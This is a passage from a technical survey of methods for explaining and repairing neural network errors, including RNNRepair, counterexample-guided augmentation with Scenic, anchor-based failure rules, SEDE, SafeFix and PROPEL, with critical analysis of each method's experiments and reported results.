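where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Estimating the effect of H⁻¹ takes a lot of computation when there are many weights. Xie and colleagues also argued that gradients are unreliable in recurrent networks, where they tend to vanish or explode over long sequences.

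Their alternative is to measure how much two traces overlap. For a single word w in a failed input, the influential training samples are those in I(q, w), where q is the state just before w. For example, a sentence about a pencil's sharp point and one about how rude it is to point at people both contain "point". But the network is probably in a different state before reading the word in each, so neither sentence would count as influential on the other.

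At each step of an input, the method records the abstract state, its confidence scores, and the class the network would output if the input ended there. A training sample's influence is measured by how similar its record is to that of the failed input. In one of the paper's examples, an image of a handwritten digit passes through states whose most common classes are 7, 2, 3, 0 and 9, then ends in a state with a score of 0.977 for 8. A training image with nearly the same sequence would count as highly influential.

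This measures resemblance, not cause. Two sentences can follow the same path even if removing one from the training data would not change the prediction for the other, perhaps because many other training sentences have the same effect on the network.

### Repairing a misclassified sentence

Segment-level repair deals with errors that one part of the input seems to cause. Xie and colleagues give the example of "Just noticed who gave that lulz", a positive sentence that their network classified as negative.

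| Word | Class after reading it | Training samples with this word in this state |
|---|---|---|
| Just | positive | 43 |
| noticed | positive | 11 |
| who | positive | 19 |
| gave | positive | 5 |
| that | positive | 89 |
| lulz | negative | 0 |

The method marks a word as suspect if fewer than γ training samples contain it in the same state. With γ = 5, the value used in the experiments, "gave" narrowly avoids being marked. The only suspect is "lulz", which no training sample contains in the same state. The output also changes from positive to negative at "lulz".

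The repair adds the missing training examples. It picks m training sentences that have the correct label, here "positive", and that at some point put the network in the state it was in just before "lulz". It then inserts "lulz" at that point in each sentence. For example, if the network reaches that state after "that" in "I really like that song", the new training sentence is "I really like that lulz song", still labelled positive. The researchers then trained the network on the enlarged set for 40 epochs (passes through the data), the same number as for the original network.

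In the paper's formula, the m sentences come from I(q, w). The researchers cannot have done this, because that set is empty for "lulz" and has fewer than five members for any suspect word, while the experiments used up to 45 sentences. The intended pool is probably every correctly labelled sentence that passes through q, whatever word comes next.

The repair assumes that inserting the word leaves the label correct. This is plausible for "lulz" but riskier for a word that often signals the other class. All the new sentences containing the word have the same label, so the network may just learn that the word signals that class. In a filter for toxic comments, inserting "heck" into acceptable comments could prevent false alarms, but inserting a real insult could let abuse through. The experiments covered only positive sentences that the network had classified as negative, and the paper does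 not report whether the repaired networks missed more toxic comments.

### Repairing errors in whole inputs

Often no single part of an input causes the error. Suppose the network mistakes a handwritten 4 for a 9. Sample-level repair first finds the training images most similar to the failed one, by the measure above, and divides them by label. Xie and colleagues found that images with the label the network wrongly predicted, here the 9s, usually far outnumber those with the correct label. The method rotates, shifts or shears the few 4s on the list to make variants. It keeps only the variants that are more similar to the failed image than any of the 9s are, adds them to the training data, and retrains the network. It never adds the failed image or altered copies of it to the training set.

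When the influential samples have wrong labels, the remedy is to correct the labels rather than add more samples. To test this, the researchers relabelled 30% of the 7s as 1s and trained a network to tell the two digits apart. They then ranked the training images by their influence on the network's test errors, corrected the wrong labels among the top-ranked images, and counted how many errors this fixed.

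### Repair rates

The sample-level experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers. Xie and colleagues trained seven networks and found 23 images that they commonly misclassified. To repair these errors, they chose 161 new images, seven per error, and trained 50 networks on the enlarged training set. On average, these networks classified 11.7 of the 23 images correctly (50.9%), compared with 1.3 (5.7%) for networks trained on the original data and 4.3 (18.7%) for networks trained with 161 randomly chosen variants. Five of the errors disappeared in all 50 repaired networks.

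For segment-level repair, the researchers used a GRU, a simpler gated network than an LSTM, on a set of toxic comments. They used an LSTM on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences labelled by sentiment. They report the following repair rates, averaged over ten runs, for 23 errors on the comments and 115 on SST. The baseline inserted the same suspect words into randomly chosen sentences.

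| Sentences altered (m) | 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, chosen by state | 50.0% | 65.6% | 72.7% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| Toxic comments, random | 43.6% | 63.2% | 65.9% | 66.4% | 61.4% |
| SST, chosen by state | 30.4% | 52.2% | 60.9% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| SST, random | 26.1% | 21.7% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 60.9% |

Every SST figure is a whole multiple of 1/23. Averages over ten runs on 115 sentences would be very unlikely to all fit that pattern, so these results may come from fewer sentences or runs than the paper states.

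### What the comparisons isolate

The MNIST experiment is a fair test of whether the choice of added variants matters, since both training sets grew by 161 images. For these 23 errors, the choice clearly mattered. But the experiment does not show that the abstract states are needed. The researchers did not try choosing the variants closest to the failed image in pixels or in the network's raw hidden states, and either method might have worked just as well.

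In the text experiments, the random baseline was also given the word to insert. At several settings it repaired most of what the full method did, so much of the gain probably comes from showing the network more examples of the suspect word. Someone could often find that word without clustering, by looking for rare words or for the point where the output changes. The table also has no row for networks retrained without new sentences, so it doesn't show how many errors would have disappeared by chance.

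The retrained network was tested on the same 23 failures that had guided the choice of new training images. *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) warns that a network may pass such a retest by memorising the failures, and recommends testing it on failures that played no part in the retraining. Memorisation is less of a concern here because the failed inputs were kept out of the training set. Still, the method chose new images for their closeness to the 23 failures, so success on those failures is little evidence that it repairs similar errors elsewhere.

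A separate experiment measured how well the abstract states preserve the information the network uses. A linear classifier given only the sequence of states, confidence scores and interim outputs reached 97.5% accuracy on MNIST, against 98.45% for the network itself. On the toxic comments it reached 89.04%, against 92.08%. The researchers describe this as evidence of fidelity, but they compared accuracies rather than individual outputs. Two classifiers with these accuracies could disagree on as many as 4% of the digits and 19% of the comments. A classifier given only the state labels reached just 80.01% and 63%, so the confidence scores carry most of the useful information.

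### Influence functions as a rival

Xie and colleagues compared RNNRepair with influence functions only in the experiment with mislabelled 7s. The baselines included Koh and Liang's method and one by Hara and colleagues that traces influence through the steps of training. Hara's method found wrong labels fastest, but many of these had done no harm, because the network still classified the images as 7s. Koh and Liang's method and RNNRepair were better at finding the wrong labels that the network had learned, and correcting those repaired more errors.

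RNNRepair's advantage there was mainly speed. Its analysis took 1.16 seconds, compared with 70.13 for Koh and Liang's method and 5,690.66 for Hara's. However, building the map of states took another 76.37 seconds, so a single round of analysis takes slightly longer in total than Koh and Liang's method. RNNRepair saves time over that method only when someone reuses the map.

Later work weakens the argument that influence functions do not suit recurrent networks. *IDSISA* (2026), a paper on making networks forget selected training data, found that gradient-based influence estimates fail on plain recurrent networks but work on LSTMs and GRUs, the two types Xie and colleagues used, whose gates keep the gradients under control. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) found in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that a sample's estimated influence fades as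 training continues, which limits what the estimates can predict. But they also corrected mistakes in language and vision networks with only a few more training steps on influential examples. Influence functions would therefore have been a reasonable baseline for the repair experiments too.

On large language models, similarity seems to work better than gradients. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones, then tried to trace its harmful answers back to the harmful examples. They found the right kind of example 97.7% of the time by comparing the model's internal representations, and 7.3% of the time with the best influence-function method. This supports Xie and colleagues' choice of similarity over gradients, though the test used raw representations without abstract states. The test also favours similarity, because it assumes that the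 harmful examples are the ones responsible for a harmful answer.

### Effect on overall accuracy

The main paper gives no overall accuracy after repair, which would show whether a repair causes more errors than it removes. *AIREPAIR* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested RNNRepair on three recurrent networks trained on MNIST. Accuracy started between 98.5% and 99%, and fell by 0.09 percentage points for an LSTM, 0.06 for a bidirectional LSTM and 0.33 for a GRU. DeepState, another retraining method for recurrent networks, raised accuracy by 0.05 to 0.19 points.

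These changes are small, but so was the number of errors repaired in the original experiment. If Song and colleagues used MNIST's standard test set of 10,000 images, the GRU made about 33 more mistakes after repair than before. They did not report how many of the targeted errors the method fixed, so readers cannot weigh the repairs against the lost accuracy.

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison of repair methods, tested 16 methods, all on image classification, and did not include RNNRepair. It kept the repair data separate from the test data and criticised earlier studies that had mixed them. Methods that retrain or adjust the whole network corrected 14.82% of test errors on average, compared with 7.32% for methods that alter selected neurons. Methods corrected more than 5% of errors without reducing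 accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases. Those that corrected more errors usually introduced more new ones. RNNRepair's 50.9% is not comparable with these averages because it refers to errors that the method had targeted individually.

Researchers disagree somewhat about whether retraining is the right approach. In *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that retraining takes substantial resources and cannot guarantee that a particular defect will be repaired. They describe a shift towards changing a few of the network's weights directly, and cite RNNRepair as an early way of locating faults for that kind of repair, although RNNRepair itself changes the weights through ordinary retraining. *RepTran* (2026), which repairs transformers by searching for better values of selected weights, treats the two approaches as complementary.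 It recommends full retraining for overall improvement when time and data allow, and direct repair for more controlled changes when they don't.

### Explaining errors without searching for them

RNNRepair uses neither a specification nor a model checker. A model checker could find the braking automaton's fault before anyone had seen it happen, but RNNRepair could explain it only after someone had recorded the failure and supplied the correct output. Spurious counterexamples cannot arise, because RNNRepair works only on errors the network has made. Its explanation of an error may be wrong if the clustering groups hidden states that the network treats differently.

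An engineer could search the table for words that the network has rarely or never processed in a given state, without waiting for an error. But a low count shows only that the network had little training on that combination of word and state. The network processed "gave" correctly in a state where the word appeared in only five training samples, and it probably handles many rarer combinations correctly too. Someone would still have to write and label inputs that produce these combinations.

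Later work has mostly used abstract states for diagnosis. *PAFL* (Ishimoto, Kondo and colleagues, 2023) turned recurrent networks into probabilistic automata and scored sequences of transitions by how suspicious they were. The scores identified faulty parts only when the sequences had more than one transition, which suggests that RNNRepair's test of one word in one state may be too narrow. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gave programmers an interactive diagram of the states. In a study with 28 participants, those who used it identified the causes of errors more accurately than those who used LIME, a popular tool that explains one prediction at a time.

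*LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to large language models. It attached to each part of the map a measure of how well the model was behaving, and used this to detect abnormal behaviour on new inputs. For adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to mislead the model, the detector reached an AUC of 83%, meaning it would rank a random attack above a random normal input about 83% of the time. The method does more than explain known errors, but someone must still supply the inputs, and Song and colleagues did not use the results for retraining.

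It is also uncertain how well such maps represent transformers. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) tested them on small artificial problems with known hidden states and transitions. The maps recovered the transitions well when the states were easy to infer from the visible data, but when the states were hard to infer, the maps of trained transformers were no better than those of untrained ones.

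## Failure rules for vision networks tested in simulators

RNNRepair relies on people to find errors and label them. For networks that process images, a simulator can help with both. It can render thousands of scenes and, since it placed every object, label each image without human help.

A simulator also lets researchers write failure rules that engineers can understand. A rule about the brightness of individual pixels would mean little to an engineer, but the simulator builds each image from a short list of settings, such as the weather, the hour and the distance to the nearest car. Researchers can run the network on many scenes, record which ones it gets wrong, and look for a failure rule in terms of these settings. Such a rule predicts errors rather than outputs, so the right tests for it are precision and recall, not fidelity. High precision means that the network usually fails when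 the rule applies, and high recall means that the rule covers a large share of the network's failures.

### Retraining on counterexamples

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) worked with squeezeDet, a network that draws boxes around the cars in a road image. Their image generator pasted one to three cars onto a road background. Its 14 settings included the background, the position of each car, and the brightness and contrast. For each image, they computed precision (the share of the network's boxes that matched a car) and recall (the share of the cars that the network found). An image counted as a counterexample if either was below 0.75.

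The researchers trained the network on 1,500 random images, and its precision and recall on 750 others were both about 0.98. It failed on about 1% of random images, but they could keep generating images until they had enough of these failures, or counterexamples. They collected 1,500 with each of four sampling methods, added half to the training set and kept half for testing. On a mixed test set of counterexamples, the original network had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.76. Adding 750 randomly sampled counterexamples to the training set raised these to 0.77 and 0.88. Adding cropped, flipped and blurred copies of existing training images, a standard technique, raised them only to 0.70 and 0.81.

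The experiment lacks a comparison with 750 new images chosen at random. Random images would probably have helped less, since the network already handles about 99% of them correctly.

To find out what the failures had in common, Dreossi and colleagues recorded the settings of each counterexample in an "error table" and looked for the most frequent combinations. Among 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with a white car facing away from the camera and the other cars facing towards it. The researchers summarised this as a failure to detect white cars driving away on forest roads. But an error table contains only failures. To show that the network fails unusually often on this combination, one would also need to know how often it handled the combination correctly.

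For numerical settings, the paper uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. According to the method section, a setting with a large value in this direction hardly matters to the failure, but according to the results section, the network is sensitive to such a setting. The first interpretation makes more sense, because a setting that varies widely among failures is probably not what they have in common.

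The error tables made failures easier to find. Sampling only from the settings that the tables singled out produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for uniform random sampling. However, a Halton sequence, which spreads its samples evenly over all the settings, produced 287 without using any information about failures.

Dreossi and colleagues also reported that 250 images chosen with the help of error tables improved the network about as much as 750 randomly sampled counterexamples. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the tables contributed little to this result, because a few hundred counterexamples seem to have been enough however the researchers chose them. In that experiment, adding about 255 randomly sampled counterexamples gave a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.92 on held-out counterexamples, and adding 750 gave 0.80 and 0.91.

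Repeating the process made new failures harder to find. Generating counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third, and the researchers abandoned a fourth round after more than 50 hours. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for testing systems that contain learned components, later included the error tables and the retraining procedure.

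### Broad and narrow conditions in Scenic

Retraining needs new images that share the important features of the past failures in an error table. *Scenic* (Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a programming language for describing such images. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. For example, it can place one car anywhere in view and a second car 4 to 10 metres behind it, slightly to one side. Each run produces a different scene that satisfies the description, and the researchers rendered these scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. To generate images that match a failure rule, an engineer adds the rule to the program as a constraint. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, still uses the language and includes a generator that writes Scenic programs from a list of manoeuvres and relative positions.

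In their first retraining experiment, Fremont and colleagues chose the failure condition themselves. They expected squeezeDet to have trouble when one car partly hides another, so they wrote a program to generate such scenes and replaced 250 of the 5,000 training images with its output. On test images of overlapping cars, the detector's precision rose from 62.8% to 68.9% and its recall from 65.7% to 67.3%. On ordinary images, both measures stayed within 0.2 points of their original values. All these figures are averages over eight training runs, which varied considerably (the initial precision was 62.8 ± 6.1).

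The second experiment started from one image in which the network mistook a single car for three. The researchers wrote nine variations of the scene, each fixing some features and varying others, and generated 150 images from each. Varying the car's model and colour raised precision to 80.3%, while varying the background raised it only to 50.5%, so the car's appearance contributed much more to the error. Further variations suggested that the car's closeness to the camera and the viewing angle also contributed.

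They then replaced 400 of the network's 4,000 training images and tested it on 400 general images.

| What replaced the 400 images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original training set) | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the failed image | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Cars close to the camera | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Cars close to the camera at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

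The first row provides the comparison that Dreossi and colleagues lacked. Its 400 images were random scenes with one car, so the table compares images chosen because of a failure with an equal number of random ones. The close-up images gave higher precision and slightly lower recall. But the paper doesn't report the spread of these figures, and a difference of 4.5 points could arise by chance if the runs varied as much as in the first experiment.

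The results also suggest that a condition used for retraining should be fairly broad. Adding the shallow angle made the condition match the original error more closely but reduced the benefit of retraining, and retraining on near-copies of the failed image made the network worse. Fremont and colleagues attribute both effects to overfitting.

### Learning failure rules with trees and anchors

Finding the cause of that error took several rounds of guessing by people who knew the system well. Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) automated the search in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*. They wrote Scenic programs for four difficult traffic situations, such as a car cutting across a striped traffic island. From each program they generated 950 images for learning rules and another 950 for testing them. They ran squeezeDet on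 every image and labelled the result "correct" if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 0.8, and "incorrect" otherwise. This gave them a table listing each scene's settings and label.

One way to get rules from such a table is to train a decision tree on it and read off the paths that end in "incorrect". The other method that the researchers tried uses anchors, which are rules that explain a model's output on one particular input. Suppose a model f gives output f(x) for input x, and r is a rule that x satisfies. *MAnchors* (2025), which presents a faster version of the algorithm, defines

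precision(r) = probability that f(z) = f(x), for z drawn from the inputs that satisfy r,

and defines coverage as the size of the region of inputs that satisfy r. An anchor for x is the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is very likely to exceed a chosen threshold, such as 0.95.

*Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method, describes an algorithm that builds an anchor one condition at a time. Suppose a detector misses a car 7 metres away, in fog, at six in the morning. The algorithm considers conditions such as "distance under 9 metres" and "fog", samples inputs that satisfy each one, and runs the detector on them. If the detector misses the car in 60% of the foggy scenes and 75% of the close-up ones, the algorithm keeps the distance condition and looks for a second. It stops when the precision is high enough.

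Computing anchors takes many queries, and rendering an image for each would have been slow. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a surrogate, a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote), to predict from a scene's settings whether the detector would be correct. They then computed anchors for the forest. The resulting rules explain the forest's predictions about the detector, so they may reflect the forest's mistakes.

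To test the rules on the detector, the researchers added each one to the original Scenic program, generated 500 new images and counted the failures. They also tried versions of both methods that first divided the correct and incorrect images by patterns of neuron activation, then learned rules for each group. The table shows the percentage of images that the detector got wrong.

| Situation | Original program | Tree | Anchor | Tree with activations | Anchor with activations |
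|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Car on traffic island | 34.7 | 70.3 | 87.2 | 73.0 | 67.4 |
| 2. Hidden car at a junction | 27.7 | 41.8 | 35.7 | 44.9 | 42.2 |
| 3. Cars merging in sun glare | 38.3 | 50.6 | 83.4 | 49.4 | 36.5 |
| 4. Sudden lane change | 10.4 | 37.5 | 57.3 | 9.9 | 17.6 |

Anchors on the forest worked best in three of the four situations. In those three, the failure rate rose by 48 percentage points on average, far too much to be chance in samples of 500, so these rules describe real weaknesses of the detector. Kim and colleagues state that all four methods helped, but two of the rules from the methods that used activations had slightly lower failure rates than the original programs.

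### Precise rules that cover few failures

The best rule for the first situation is IF the car's x-coordinate is at most −200.76 AND its distance is at most 8.84 metres AND its model is "Pranger" THEN incorrect. The rule is short, and it is informative because people would expect a detector to do better on nearby cars. But on the 950 test images, the failure rules had very low recall, in some cases zero, which means that none of the failures satisfied the rule.

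The rule for the fourth situation, for example, requires three cars to be of three particular models and restricts three of their colour values. If the program draws uniformly from 14 models and the full range of colours, as it does by default in the paper, only about one scene in 180,000 satisfies the rule. (The paper gives 0.871 as the proportion of the feature space that this rule covers, which cannot mean the proportion of scenes.) More than half of the scenes that satisfy the rule cause an error, but they are so rare that they account for a negligible share of the detector's errors.

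Kim and colleagues proposed using the narrowed programs to retrain the detector, but did not do so. Images from the fourth rule would all show the same three models in similar colours, and Fremont and colleagues' results suggest that retraining on such narrow data may help little or even do harm. Anchors seem particularly prone to being this narrow, because each one starts from a single input and Kim and colleagues selected rules by precision, using coverage only to break ties.

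One remedy is to join several rules with OR. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) did this for a different kind of rule, which predicts from a network's neuron activations whether an image contains some visible feature. Single rules were precise but often had low recall. Joining the ten rules with the highest recall for each feature raised recall on test images by about 26% for handwritten digits and 31% for images of lymphoma, and reduced precision by less than 1%. The rules came from different branches of one tree, so no image could satisfy two of them and their recalls added up. The recalls of failure rules from a tree would add up in the same way. But a learner needs enough failures to find several good rules, and in the fourth situation only about a tenth of the images were failures.

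### From real failures to simulator settings

The images and failures discussed so far have been synthetic, but engineers usually care about failures on photographs, which come without a list of simulator settings. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presented SEDE, a method that links such failures to simulator settings. The researchers tested it on three driver-monitoring networks developed with the company IEE Sensing. Two classify the direction of a person's head, and one locates 27 points on the face. The researchers trained all three mainly on simulated images, then fine-tuned and tested them on real ones.

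The first step groups the real images on which a network failed. It uses HUDD, a method the same researchers had introduced in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (2020). For each failed image, HUDD computes a heatmap of how much each neuron in a layer contributed to the output. It then clusters images with similar heatmaps, on the assumption that their failures have the same cause. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (2022) notes that comparing heatmaps can take a lot of computation when a layer has thousands of neurons.

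On its own, HUDD relies on engineers to look at a few images from each cluster and try to work out what they have in common. They can miss a cause that involves two factors, such as a turned head combined with light from a certain angle. For retraining, HUDD searches a large set of unlabelled images for those closest to the clusters, so that engineers need to label only these. *HUDD* (2022), which describes the software, adds that retraining on observed errors helps a manufacturer show regulators that it has taken steps to improve safety.

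SEDE's second step therefore looks for simulated images that resemble each cluster. It represents an image as a list of simulator settings and measures

d = (heatmap distance from the image to the cluster's most central member) / (radius of the cluster),

so an image belongs to the cluster if d is at most 1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates and recombines the best candidates so far, then runs three searches:

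1. The first looks for 25 varied images that belong to the cluster. A candidate outside the cluster gets a better score for moving closer, and a candidate inside gets a better score for differing from its nearest neighbour.
2. The second looks for an image near each of these that also belongs to the cluster and makes the network fail.
3. The third looks for an image near each failing one that the network handles correctly.

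The pairs of similar failing and passing images help locate the boundary between failure and success. Together, the searches took an average of 80 hours with a simple face simulator and 400 hours with a more detailed one, apparently for each cluster.

In the third step, an algorithm called PART learns rules from the settings of the failing and passing images. It builds part of a decision tree, turns the leaf that covers the most images into a rule, removes those images, and starts again with the rest. The result is an ordered list, in which the first matching line applies. The paper gives an example that, with simpler names for the angles of the head, amounts to this:

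```
turn above 50.34:              error
turn below 13.34:              correct
tilt above 60, turn above 30:  error
tilt at most 60:               correct
anything else:                 error
```

SEDE combines the lines that end in "error" into one condition, which here simplifies to "turn above 50.34, or turn at least 13.34 and tilt above 60". This condition can leave out an important setting. If everyone in a cluster is looking up, for example, the failing and passing images share that trait, so PART can't use it to tell them apart. SEDE therefore adds the range that each unused setting takes among the failing images.

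Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 images from each of the 26 conditions. For the head-pose network that used the simple simulator, accuracy was 87.0% on random simulated images and averaged 50.0% under the failure rules, with a low of 6.2%. For the head-pose network that used the detailed simulator, accuracy fell from 85.2% to an average of 49.2%. For the network that locates facial points, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 26.0%. That network was much more accurate on real images (80.06%), so many of its errors on simulated faces probably have little to do with its errors on real ones.

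### Accuracy gains in the in-car networks

The fourth step generates 50 new images from each rule, labels them using the simulator's settings, and fine-tunes the network on the new images along with all the real training images and 5% of the original simulated ones. For simulators that can't supply labels, *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) recommends that engineers label the failing images by hand before retraining.

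The researchers compared SEDE with two baselines that added the same number of simulated images. One chose the images at random, and the other used HUDD to select random images close to the clusters. The table gives accuracy on real images, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Network | Before | Random images | HUDD | SEDE | Gain from SEDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial points | 80.06% | 77.41% | 79.94% | 86.14% | 6.07 points |
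| Head pose, simple simulator | 51.65% | 44.33% | 45.80% | 56.15% | 4.50 points |
| Head pose, detailed simulator | 51.03% | 55.57% | 60.65% | 69.68% | 18.65 points |

SEDE beat the better baseline by 6 to 10 points on every network. The baselines made two of the networks worse, perhaps because random images from the simple simulator rarely contain what causes the real failures and so shift the training data further towards easy cases.

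The size of the gains is less certain than the ranking. In each repetition, the researchers retrained the network three times and kept the version with the highest accuracy on the test set. The clusters also came from failures on that test set, so the retraining targeted the same images that were later used to measure the gains. HUDD had both advantages too, which makes it the fairer comparison. For head pose, the test set was 500 pictures of one person, and all the real training pictures showed one other person, so the gain of 18.65 points may not carry over to other drivers.

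The comparison also does not show how much the rules contributed. The searches in the second step had already produced failing images with correct labels. Fahmy and colleagues could have retrained the networks on these images, or run the searches longer to get more, without learning any rules. The rules do let engineers generate further images with little computation and estimate how often the dangerous conditions occur on the road, which safety analysis requires.

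### Failures that the vocabulary cannot express

A failure rule can include only the settings that the simulator controls. In SEDE, HUDD found 31 clusters of real failures, but the researchers obtained rules for only 26. For four of the other clusters, the search never produced an image that belonged to the cluster, which Fahmy and colleagues attribute to their limited control over the simple simulator. For the fifth, it produced images that belonged, but none made the network fail. The people in that cluster's images may have been wearing jewellery, which the simulator could not draw.

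Kim and colleagues had the opposite problem, a cause of failure that appeared in the images but not in the settings. In the second of their four situations, the game placed pedestrians close to the camera although the Scenic program contained none, and the detector often mistook them for cars. The researchers could neither remove the pedestrians nor record where they were. They suspect this is why anchors did poorly there, raising the failure rate only from 27.7% to 35.7%.

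Suppose that the braking network fails at moderate speeds on wet roads, but the table of scenes doesn't record whether the road is wet. A learner can still find that failures cluster at speeds between 14 and 20 metres per second and gaps of 25 to 50 metres. But if a fifth of the scenes are wet, the precision of a rule based on these ranges cannot exceed about 20%. The learner may discard the rule, or add an irrelevant condition that happens to fit the recorded failures. If the network were retrained on images generated from the rule, most of them would show dry roads, where it had no problem.

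Vocabulary also affects how widely a rule applies. One of Kim and colleagues' rules for correct detections was that the x-coordinate is at least −198.1. Because the camera was fixed, this meant that the other car was more than 11 metres away. A rule about distance might hold elsewhere on the map, where the x-coordinate rule would be useless. The researchers added distance to the list of settings because they thought it might matter, and in general someone has to choose the settings before the learning starts.

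HUDD's clusters avoid this limit because they depend on the network's activity, not a list of settings. An engineer who looked at the fifth cluster could notice the jewellery and ask for a better simulator. SEDE gives up some of that flexibility to produce explicit rules, but it shows which clusters it failed to reproduce.

### Attributes instead of simulator settings

Recent work on failure rules often uses no simulator and takes the vocabulary for its rules from a model that processes both images and text. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) used such a model to propose attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, and then to tag every image in a dataset. A failure rule is a combination of tags, such as "small object, dark background", for which the tested network has low accuracy.

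The number of possible combinations grows very quickly, but adding a condition can never increase the number of images that satisfy a rule. Chen and colleagues could therefore discard any combination with fewer than 10 images, along with everything more specific. This made the search up to 510 times as fast as checking every combination, though it may miss rare failures. They could not prune by accuracy in the same way, since an extra condition can raise or lower it. To repair a network, the method tags additional images and prioritizes those that match the worst rules. The paper reports better repairs than earlier methods achieved.

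*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generated the new training images. One task was to predict from a photograph whether a person is wearing lipstick. The method flagged an attribute if fewer than 5% of the validation images had it and the network's accuracy on those images was at least one point below average. For one network, the flagged attributes were red hair, brown skin and a sad expression. An image generator then edited training photographs to add these attributes while keeping their labels, and a second model rejected faulty edits. With 1,000 edited photographs, accuracy rose from 90.68% to 91.69% for a ResNet, from 85.07% to 87.65% for a vision transformer, and from 89.85% to 90.72% for CLIP, three common types of vision network.

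They also tested whether the diagnosis mattered. Yellow and red hair are both rare in the data, but CLIP had low accuracy only on yellow hair. Adding edited photographs with yellow hair raised accuracy on people with yellow hair by 5.14 points, while adding ones with red hair lowered accuracy on people with red hair by 0.81 points. This is evidence that rarity alone is a poor guide to which images a network needs. Part of the difference is to be expected, though, because the network had more room to improve on yellow hair.

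A second weakness of all these results is that Xu and colleagues used the same validation images to find the weak groups and to measure the improvement. A small group can have low accuracy partly by chance, and a retrained network would then tend to do better on it even if the new images had no effect.

Their other task was classifying ten kinds of object. A ResNet's accuracy rose from 65.85% to 75.61% on objects with a fabric texture and from 69.90% to 74.76% on pink ones. The validation set had 2,600 images, so each of these groups contained fewer than 130, and the two increases together amount to at most 18 more correct answers. Overall accuracy rose by 2.27 points, or about 59 images. The researchers concluded that the gains were concentrated on the groups they had targeted, but at least two thirds of the net improvement came from images outside those groups, where the failure rules had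 not predicted errors.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed list of attributes cannot deal with failures it doesn't describe. Replacing the simulator's settings with such a list therefore doesn't remove that limit, but it does allow rules about things that few simulators offer. *GH-ESD* (2025) found that an object detector had trouble with bicycles partly hidden by a person. It searched the existing training set for matching bicycles and gave them more weight during retraining, which improved both precision and recall for bicycles. This method needs no simulator or image generator, but it works only if the training set already contains enough examples of the failure.

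## Alternating between a program and a neural policy

The methods covered so far correct a network through its training data. If a surrogate can control the system by itself, an engineer or an algorithm can instead correct the surrogate directly and build the next neural policy from it. Three methods published between 2019 and 2021 do roughly this. They turn a symbolic policy into a partly or wholly neural one, train it, turn the result back into a symbolic policy, and repeat.

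### A program plus a neural correction

*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Le and colleagues, 2019) introduced PROPEL, a method for learning policies that are short programs. Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy by gradient steps, which are small changes to its parameters that increase its expected reward. This works well for networks but badly for programs, because discrete changes such as adding a branch have no gradient. Earlier methods therefore trained a network and then searched once for a program to imitate it, but the program can perform much worse than the network.

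PROPEL adds the outputs of a program π and a network f:

h(s) = π(s) + λf(s),

where s is the current state and λ, between 0 and 1, limits the network's influence. The actions have to be numbers, such as a steering angle or a brake pressure. Each round has two steps. In the update step, the program stays fixed while a new network, with random initial weights, takes a series of gradient steps

f ← f − ηλ∇J(π + λf),

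where J is the expected total cost of the combined policy and η is the step size. The projection step then looks for the program closest to the combined policy:

π_new = the π′ in Π that minimises D(π′, h),

where Π is the set of programs that the language allows and D measures disagreement, for example as the squared difference between outputs.

In practice, projection is a form of imitation. The algorithm runs the combined policy, records its action in each state, and searches for a program that reproduces these actions. The program's mistakes may lead it into states that the combined policy never visited, so the algorithm also runs the program, records what the combined policy would have done in the states it visits, and searches again with the larger data set. This procedure is called DAgger.

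Here is a simplified version of a program that PROPEL found for the accelerator of a simulated racing car:

```
if -0.011 < track_position < 0.011:
    accelerate = PID(engine_speed, target=0.45)
else:
    accelerate = PID(engine_speed, target=0.39)
```

A PID controller calculates its output from the gap between a sensor reading and a target, the sum of past gaps, and how fast the gap is changing. This program aims for a higher engine speed when the car is near the middle of the track. Verma and colleagues used an automatic prover to show, in 0.49 seconds, that the acceleration cannot jump by 0.63 or more while the engine speed is nearly constant.

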